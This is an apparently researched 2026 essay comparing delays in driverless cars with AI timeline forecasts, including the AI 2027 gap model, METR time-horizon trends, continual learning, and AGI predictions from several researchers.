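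Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and its worst recent problems have been on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 and paused those rides in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July, but cars kept entering closed lanes. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. A second recall followed 11 more incidents, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

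Tesla is further behind but growing quickly. It started carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front seat. By 3 September 2026 its taxis had driven a million miles without one, up from 380,000 in late July, as James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. In late October Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Outside the United States, the Chinese company Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025.

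Private owners are still waiting for driverless cars. Tesla has said that customers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use them.

### Which delays were technical

Until 2020 the main obstacle was technical. Arizona had few rules against driverless cars and Waymo had plenty of money, but Waymo kept a person behind the wheel on most rides there because it did not trust the system to drive alone. Brin's error of about three years roughly measures how far people underestimated the technical problem.

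Since then, deployment has probably accounted for more of the wait. Waymo had a working service in 2020 and needed six years to reach 14 cities, because it had to buy cars, map streets, build depots and test in each place. Slow approvals don't always cause such delays. California's DMV approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego in November 2025, and the utilities commission approved it in mid-August 2026. But in early July, Waymo was still only preparing to drive there without a specialist behind the wheel. It opened to its first public riders at the start of September, so waiting for the second approval delayed it by a few weeks at most.

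The freeway ban is the opposite case. A regulator imposed it, but Waymo had already tried and failed to fix how its cars behave in construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier recalls over flooded roads and stopped school buses. Waymo can run a service despite such unsolved problems by keeping its cars off certain roads or stopping in bad weather. In May 2026 it suspended all rides in four southern cities because of storms and flooding (SFist, 2026). A privately owned car that could go anywhere would require solving many more of these problems.

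Tesla's delay was almost entirely technical. By 2019 it had sold hundreds of thousands of cars that Musk said had the hardware to drive themselves, so working software could have turned them into robotaxis quickly wherever regulators agreed. The software was not good enough, and in January 2025 Musk admitted that many of the cars would also need a new computer.

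## The AI 2027 forecast and its list of remaining gaps

The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave estimates of how long each remaining problem would take, which companies announcing dates for driverless cars seldom did. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI might reach the scenario's first big step, doing all the coding at a leading AI company. It lists seven gaps between doing well on a benchmark and reaching that step, estimates how many months each would take to cross, and adds them up. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

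### The target and the starting point

The forecast's target is a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers would run 15,000 such agents. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

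The forecast starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a typical task, the AI must make training code run faster, and a program scores the result. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person would average. A curve fitted to past high scores reached that level in 2026.

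### Seven gaps

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can still be a poor software engineer, because its tasks are short, involve little code and are scored automatically. The table gives each forecaster's median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
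| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
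| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so AI has to reach them in order, and the time needed to close each gap adds to the total. The simulation also assumes that the gaps are correlated, because if one turns out harder than expected, the others probably will too.

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland assumed that an AI saturating RE-Bench could do tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability and would need to reach about 89 hours, both midpoints of wide ranges. That increase takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling. The full simulation gives 18 months.

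The estimate for the feedback gap depends much more on judgement. On RE-Bench, an AI can make many attempts and submit the one with the best score. Lifland guessed that losing this option would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are much harder to evaluate than RE-Bench tasks, even without repeated attempts. He then took 10% to 50% of the result, because an AI that could already manage huge projects would have learned most of the necessary skills. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, with a midpoint of six. FutureSearch's estimate was three times as long, partly because AI agents had used RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

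FutureSearch's estimates for the gaps add up to 75 months and Lifland's to 42.5, although FutureSearch gave the shortest estimate for the time-horizon gap. FutureSearch's higher total therefore comes entirely from the other gaps, which have less data.

### One run of the calculation

The simulation draws a value from every range thousands of times, but a single run using the midpoint of each of Lifland's ranges shows how it works. His midpoint for RE-Bench saturation, measured from April 2025, is mid-October 2026. The 42.5 months of work on the gaps then remains, but it should take less time because AI will be speeding up AI research.

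Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. In this run, algorithms improve 1.17 times as fast as in 2024 when RE-Bench is saturated, and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The part above 1 grows exponentially in between. After a share x of the gaps, the overall pace is

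pace = 1 + ½ × 0.17 × (7.5 / 0.17)^x

The pace is about 1.1 at the start, 1.6 halfway and 4.75 at the end, which shortens the 42.5 months to about 26. Companies also have better models internally than they have released, which takes off about another month. The forecast therefore puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in early November 2028.

The code that produced the published results mistakenly applied the exponential growth to the whole multiplier instead of only the part above 1, so AI sped up research too much in the middle of each run. With this incorrect formula, the same run ends around the start of July 2028. The forecasters reported the bug in December 2025 and said it had moved the full model's median by about nine months.

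Lifland's published median was December 2028, several months later than this run. One reason is that when problems are solved one after another, the median total time is longer than the sum of the median times for each problem. The simulation also slows progress from about 2028, on the assumption that companies cannot keep increasing their investment and hiring at the same rate.

### Medians, and a second method without problems

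| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Extending time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Each range has an 80% chance of containing the true date. Lifland's overall median is two years later than his gap model's because he allowed for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy. In August 2026 he said he had also distrusted the model because of unknown unknowns, and was glad he had (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The scenario is set in 2027 because that was one of the most likely single years, although Lifland's forecast put most of the probability on later years.

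The second method extends the trend in METR's time horizons, without listing any problems. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR also reports the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which in early 2025 was about a fifth of the 50% length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

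Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on tasks like METR's, because those tasks leave out so much of what makes real work hard. Getting from 15 minutes to 10 years of work takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would end in spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they would take 37 months and end in spring 2028. Lifland gave this faster case a 45% chance. Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half of work would be enough. That takes ten doublings, which moves the two dates to late 2028 and summer 2027.

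Lifland gave the gap method more weight because it involves listing what is missing. The horizon method uses one number, the required horizon, to account for everything METR's tasks leave out. His range for that number ran from one month to 1,200 years.

### Objections to the structure

The blogger titotal criticised both methods in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years then delays the superhuman coder by only about four months. Changing the starting point also has little effect, since an AI limited to one-second tasks in March 2025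 would reach 10 years only five months after one that could already do 15-minute tasks.

Lifland had answered part of this in May. He said anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a lower chance of acceleration, and he changed the model so that acceleration becomes more likely as horizons grow. This addresses the one-second example but not the 1,200-year one, because the curve is still nearly vertical when horizons are long.

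Another of titotal's objections was that quite different curves fit METR's few data points about equally well and give very different dates. The simulation also drew its saturation dates from ranges the forecasters had chosen and did not directly use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They consider this unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

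The output is therefore best treated as the forecasters' opinions, combined consistently, and not as a measurement. It is still useful, because a reader who thinks six months is too short for the feedback gap can replace that number and see how the output changes. The criticism is a reason to expect a later date only where it concerns assumptions that made the forecast too early, such as the steep curve.

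There was some evidence for acceleration. METR's data showed time horizons doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 onwards. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers another possible explanation for part of this acceleration. He reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. At the faster rate, the best systems' horizons would have grown from about 5 minutes to an hour in the year before March 2025, mostly within the range where difficulty barely rises.

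### Gaps that are not on the list

A list of gaps can also be incomplete. As with driverless cars, new difficulties may appear only after coding agents have mastered the earlier ones. When an interviewer asked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025 what the bottlenecks were, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025) quoted this to support its slower forecast.

AI 2027 answers this objection with its seventh gap, which covers problems not on the list. This gap makes up 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's. Lifland's experience suggests that 13% may be too low, since he wrote that fast progress on benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him while the effect on real work was smaller than he expected. If the unlisted gaps were as large as the six listed ones together, the run above would take 45 months after saturation instead of 26. Continual learning may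 be one of the unlisted gaps.

However, nobody can check an allowance for unknown gaps in advance, and a forecaster can make it large enough to justify any date. The estimates for the named gaps can at least be tested if someone builds the right benchmark.

### Revisions from 2025 to 2026

Lifland first revised the model within about a month, in May 2025, to reflect diminishing returns to research effort and address several smaller points. The gap method's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, and the horizon method's from August 2027 to February 2029.

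In December 2025 the authors replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which had no list of gaps. It forecast when a somewhat easier milestone, the "automated coder", would be reached. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model estimated the date from the time horizon such a coder would need.

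| Forecast | Milestone | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Some news articles in January 2026 reported that the group had changed its forecasts since *AI 2027*. In reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) showed that the group's estimates had moved gradually. Comparing the scenario's year with a later median can easily exaggerate the change.

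By April both forecasters had moved to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that coding agents had improved faster than they expected and that new models had continued METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need a horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Lifland put that requirement at 125 years. In a comment under the AI Futures Project update, he calculated that changing Kokotajlo's one year to 125 moves the date by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The difference is small, again, because the curve is so steep. Another commenter complained that no company faces the choice that defines the milestone, so people could argue indefinitely about whether AI had reached it. Lifland agreed and asked for a better definition.

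In August the group began to rely mainly on a different quantity, how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If engineers were really only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be May 2029, so even an error this large in the starting figure moves the date by only a year, provided the doubling time is right.

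### How fast events moved compared with the scenario

The group also checks events against the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% with data up to July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included. The scenario places the move from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that move would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

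In November one important measure, how much AI speeds up progress, moved ahead of the scenario. METR had examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder to reach than either kind of coder, because a company that had reached it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

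This is a large revision to base mainly on one report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's range is also wide. A twofold acceleration and an 80% share for AI give 2^0.8, or about 1.7, but the same calculation at the low end of the range gives only 1.2.

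The group also tried other methods. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave a date of late 2027, and extrapolating from employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on information from a single company, so they are less independent than they look.

The original gap model gives a similar answer. In the run above, progress reaches 1.7 times the 2024 pace after AI has crossed 55% of the gaps, about seven months before the superhuman coder arrives. Counting seven months from November 2026 gives an arrival in the middle of 2027. However, the model assumes a fixed relation between the speed-up and the share of gaps crossed, and the forecasters chose that relation themselves.

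### METR's time horizons in November 2026

METR's latest general results can be used to check the horizon forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), to which Jurkovic contributed, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours at 50% reliability on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have given about 22 hours by then, and the accelerating curve about 48. Growth was therefore slightly faster than the constant rate and much slower than the accelerating one, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

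The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in these times changes the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

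A single measurement can mislead a forecaster. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The next month a new model scored about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR measured in November is close to her original prediction, although METR used the new tasks.

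### Which gaps have closed

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. AI has therefore probably saturated RE-Bench or come close, though saturation in the forecast means matching the best person.

The time-horizon gap is still open for public models. If the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now between five and six hours, and the milestone is about 89 hours. Reaching it would take four more doublings, or a little over 14 months at the current rate. Lifland's estimate of 18 months for this gap looks about right so far.

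The engineering complexity gap looks largely closed where a computer can check the work. Claude's 17-million-line Riemann proof is far longer than the milestone's 500,000 lines, but ordinary software rarely comes with feedback as good as a proof checker's.

The feedback gap is the clearest one still open. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test goes beyond the coding that the target requires, but both depend on judging work without an answer key. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole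 result.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that this gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks at the start of September, 26.7 hours, with figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes for real work. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the remaining difference may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. Even so, a ratio of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. That matches FutureSearch's estimate for the feedback gap and is three times Lifland's.

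The specialization gap seems to have been as small as the forecasters expected, since AI could hardly be speeding up research at Anthropic if it could not work on the company's own projects. There is less evidence about parallel projects, because OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents all worked towards one proof, while the milestone requires separate codebases that fit together. The cost-and-speed gap cannot close until AI can do the whole job, including the parts without tests.

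## Continual learning and the date of general AI

The *AI 2027* forecast did not list continual learning as a separate gap, yet researchers often name it first when asked what AI still lacks, according to the forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. Well-informed people's predictions of when it will be solved range from 2026 to 2036.

### What a model keeps from a conversation

A language model is a network of artificial neurons. Numbers called weights control how strongly the neurons affect one another, and training a model means adjusting them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that companies freeze the weights before they release a model, so nothing a user types changes them.

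A model can still improve within a conversation, because it uses everything written so far to produce the next word. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing essays with one. Its first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it to the model, its next suggestions are good, because it has an example of what he wants. The next session starts without that example and with the same weights as before.

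Companies have added memory aids that let a chatbot save notes about a user in a database and look them up later, or let a coding agent condense a long session into a summary. Anything left out of the notes or summary is lost. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

With continual learning, experience would change the model itself, and its skill would build up over months as an employee's does. Patel compares the present method to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives the next one written notes. He thinks no notes, however good, would let a beginner play well at the first attempt.

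### Forgetting, cost and feedback

Developers could keep training a model after its release, but new training tends to overwrite what the model already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on a new task can make a model fail an old one. The model multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, and adds the results. Its old task is to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, which it does with a = 1 and b = 1. Its new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, since the second input is zero. The model then answers 4 on the old task. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would handle both tasks, but training reaches them only if someone mixes the old examples in with the new ones.

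Developers mix in old data, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Low-rank adaptation takes less, because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition might be two strips of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The method works for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

Running many personal versions of a model also costs more than running one shared version. A chip must read the model's weights from memory to produce each word, and one read can serve many conversations that use the same weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only with more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations on the same weights. A single user with personal weights might need over a hundred times as much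 computing for the same output. A large company could generate enough traffic to run its own version efficiently, and personalizing a model with small additions to shared weights would avoid much of the extra cost.

A third obstacle is the scarcity of feedback on the job. A model using a proof checker can find out at once whether it has succeeded, but an employee may get one vague remark in a month. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply to Patel appears in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree and are shrinking. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks more is needed. He told Transformer that a system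 would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb new information without losing the old.

### Patel's date of 2032

Patel thought employees were useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence. Users cannot teach a model this way, so he expected models to take over many tasks but few whole jobs. After spending over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, he rated the models five out of ten at simple work such as tidying transcripts. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Since he saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, he did not expect it within the next few years.

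He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would.

The argument supports "not in the next few years" much better than it supports 2032. Patel chose 2032 because seven years is a long time in AI, since the first GPT model had only just come out seven years earlier. That is an estimate of how fast the whole field moves, so it would have given the same date for almost any missing ability. His forecast was also less sceptical than his title suggests. He expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop after 2030, because developers cannot keep quadrupling their computing power every year. If the chance of learning on the job follows the same pattern, even odds by the end of 2032 imply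 a chance of more than one in three by the end of 2030.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel changed how he expected continual learning to develop more than when he expected it to arrive. In June he had already expected a flawed early version to come first, but he had also expected the value of AI models to jump suddenly once someone solved the problem. By December he expected gradual progress that would not give the first successful company a runaway lead. Developers have steadily improved models' ability to learn within a conversation since GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. He expected continual learning to improve gradually too, with an early version from one of the leading companies in 2026 and human-level performance perhaps five to ten years after that.

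Patel also had a new argument, based on how AI companies spend their money. They were paying for environments in which models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that could learn on the job would not need this practice, so Patel inferred that the companies did not expect one soon. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argued that her job contains hundreds of such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody can build a training programme for each.

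The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that thought continual learning had a 50% chance of arriving within two years would still want a product to sell in the meantime. Patel also grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, instead of separately for every customer.

### Forecasts of an earlier solution

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". He gave no date, but Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

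| Forecaster | When | Forecast for continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei | August 2025 | Easier than it seems, no date |
| Patel | December 2025 | Early version in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years later |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |

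Kokotajlo, whose reply to Patel is also in Mowshowitz's post, agreed with most of the essay. His date was earlier because he expected AI to automate coding by about early 2028 and to speed up research from then on, so an advance that seems likely to take until 2032 would come later in 2028. He also expected clumsy versions of continual learning first, in which a company retrains its model on recent work every week and eventually every day.

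Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the lack of continual learning looked like the kind of limit that holds until someone finds a "magic trick". His example was the training method behind reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. Patel had used the same example to argue for patience, because the idea looks simple in retrospect but about two years passed between GPT-4 and the first such model, o1. Mowshowitz replied that most of those two years went into having the idea and committing to it, and that carrying it out took about four months. Both accounts suggest that the wait for continual learning depends mainly on an insight, which Armstrong and Sotala thought people could hardly predict.

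### What had arrived by December 2026

The best-known published work comes from Google. Its Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen model. The small network updates its weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a model into fast-changing and slow-changing layers so that new information does not immediately displace old knowledge. HOPE, a test model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks.

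HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion by one estimate. HOPE forgot less in tests, but the tests did not show whether it could pick up new skills in real work. Liu told Transformer that HOPE was not a breakthrough, and even Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that it would be enough. Karpathy, speaking of the field in general, thought a solution was three to five big papers away.

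During 2026 new companies took up the problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of one, Engram, explain that they want to store information about each customer's changing circumstances in the model's weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is also building systems that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas he and his colleagues have already developed. But forgetting is only one of the obstacles, and a cure that works in small networks may not work in a very large one.

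Douglas's prediction had less than four weeks left on 5 December, and it looks wrong. In August the Dwarkesh Podcast still treated continual learning as a future development. In late November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor". A supporter of Douglas could answer that nobody had agreed on what "satisfying" means, but the lack of an agreed definition is a fault in the prediction.

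Patel's own test is therefore also unmet, but he gave it until 2032, so this does little to show that he was right. If the hazard rate is constant, a forecaster with a median of seven years would have given the problem an 86% chance of remaining unsolved after the first eighteen months, and one with Kokotajlo's median of three and a half years would have given it 74%. The lack of a solution so far therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the later date by only 1.16. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because Kokotajlo expected most of the progress to come near the end of his period.

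### A new date for the same unsolved problem

On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said such AI was most of a decade away.

He had changed his mind about whether AI could do AI research without continual learning, but had not decided that continual learning was nearly solved. In December 2025 he had found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. Then AI solved a Millennium problem even though, as he puts it, it could not ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at, because much of it is trying many combinations of known ideas and measuring which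 work. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before also influenced him.

In his November discussion, Patel answers Cindy Wu, who objects that someone first has to define the right measure, and that doing so is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, which people do far faster than current AI. If that measure captures what matters about continual learning, AI systems could search for a better learning method much as they search for proofs. It may not capture everything that matters, because a game gives a score within minutes, while a video editor doesn't get feedback from an audience that quickly.

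Others expect less from the same progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments much easier without making the resulting models very different in kind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, on the other side of that debate, expects superintelligence in 2027.

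Patel's forecast moved by years while continual learning, which he had called a huge bottleneck, remained unsolved. His 2025 date depended on the assumption that people would do the research at roughly their usual speed, so it was not a measure of the problem's difficulty alone.

### Two readings of one list

In interviews, Hassabis has repeatedly listed what AI lacks while predicting AGI within a few years. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses, and said AGI was probably three to five years away. A year later he told Big Technology that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, and mentioned continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. In April 2026, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, he gave a 50% chance that the remaining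 gaps need new ideas.

Bouchard's 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum has a similar list. It includes hierarchical planning, continual learning and "reliability", which is close to what Hassabis means by consistency. Bouchard nevertheless thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that nobody can predict when it will arrive after that.

Bouchard and Hassabis disagree mainly about how much of the work is already done. Bouchard holds that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems and that all six need new basic science. Hassabis thinks existing methods will be part of the final system, with at most one or two pieces still missing. A list of problems cannot settle this, because the list is the same whether each problem is 5% or 90% solved.

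Each position has a weak point. Bouchard argues that we do not understand the science well enough to predict it, and rejects extrapolating from either fast or slow progress. That is a reason for wide uncertainty, but "very unlikely within ten years" is a fairly confident forecast, and the essay supports it only with what Bouchard calls a vague intuition. Hassabis has to explain why new ideas would come so quickly if they are needed. Suppose AGI has a median wait of two years if existing methods are enough and ten years if they are not, each with a constant hazard rate. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall median is about four years. For the overall median to be two and a half years, the median wait when new ideas are needed would have to be little more than three. His list does not justify a wait that short, though Hassabis may believe in one and AI's help with research might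 justify it.

In October 2026 Hassabis predicted that general AI would arrive in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, though other outlets cite longer periods. Kanchwala also quotes him as saying he was "updating nearer and nearer". That is true compared with early 2026, but his January 2025 forecast already pointed to 2028–2030. The dates have barely moved since then, and the years remaining have shrunk mostly because time has passed.

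Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, defines two levels of AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

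Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something closer to Legg's full AGI. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes to test for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Legg's intervals put full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, later than any date in Hassabis's range, so the two men disagree even though their headline forecasts look similar.

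### One forecast for each problem

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes asking people when researchers will solve each remaining problem, instead of asking for a single AGI date. The writer guesses that most people would then give later dates for AGI.

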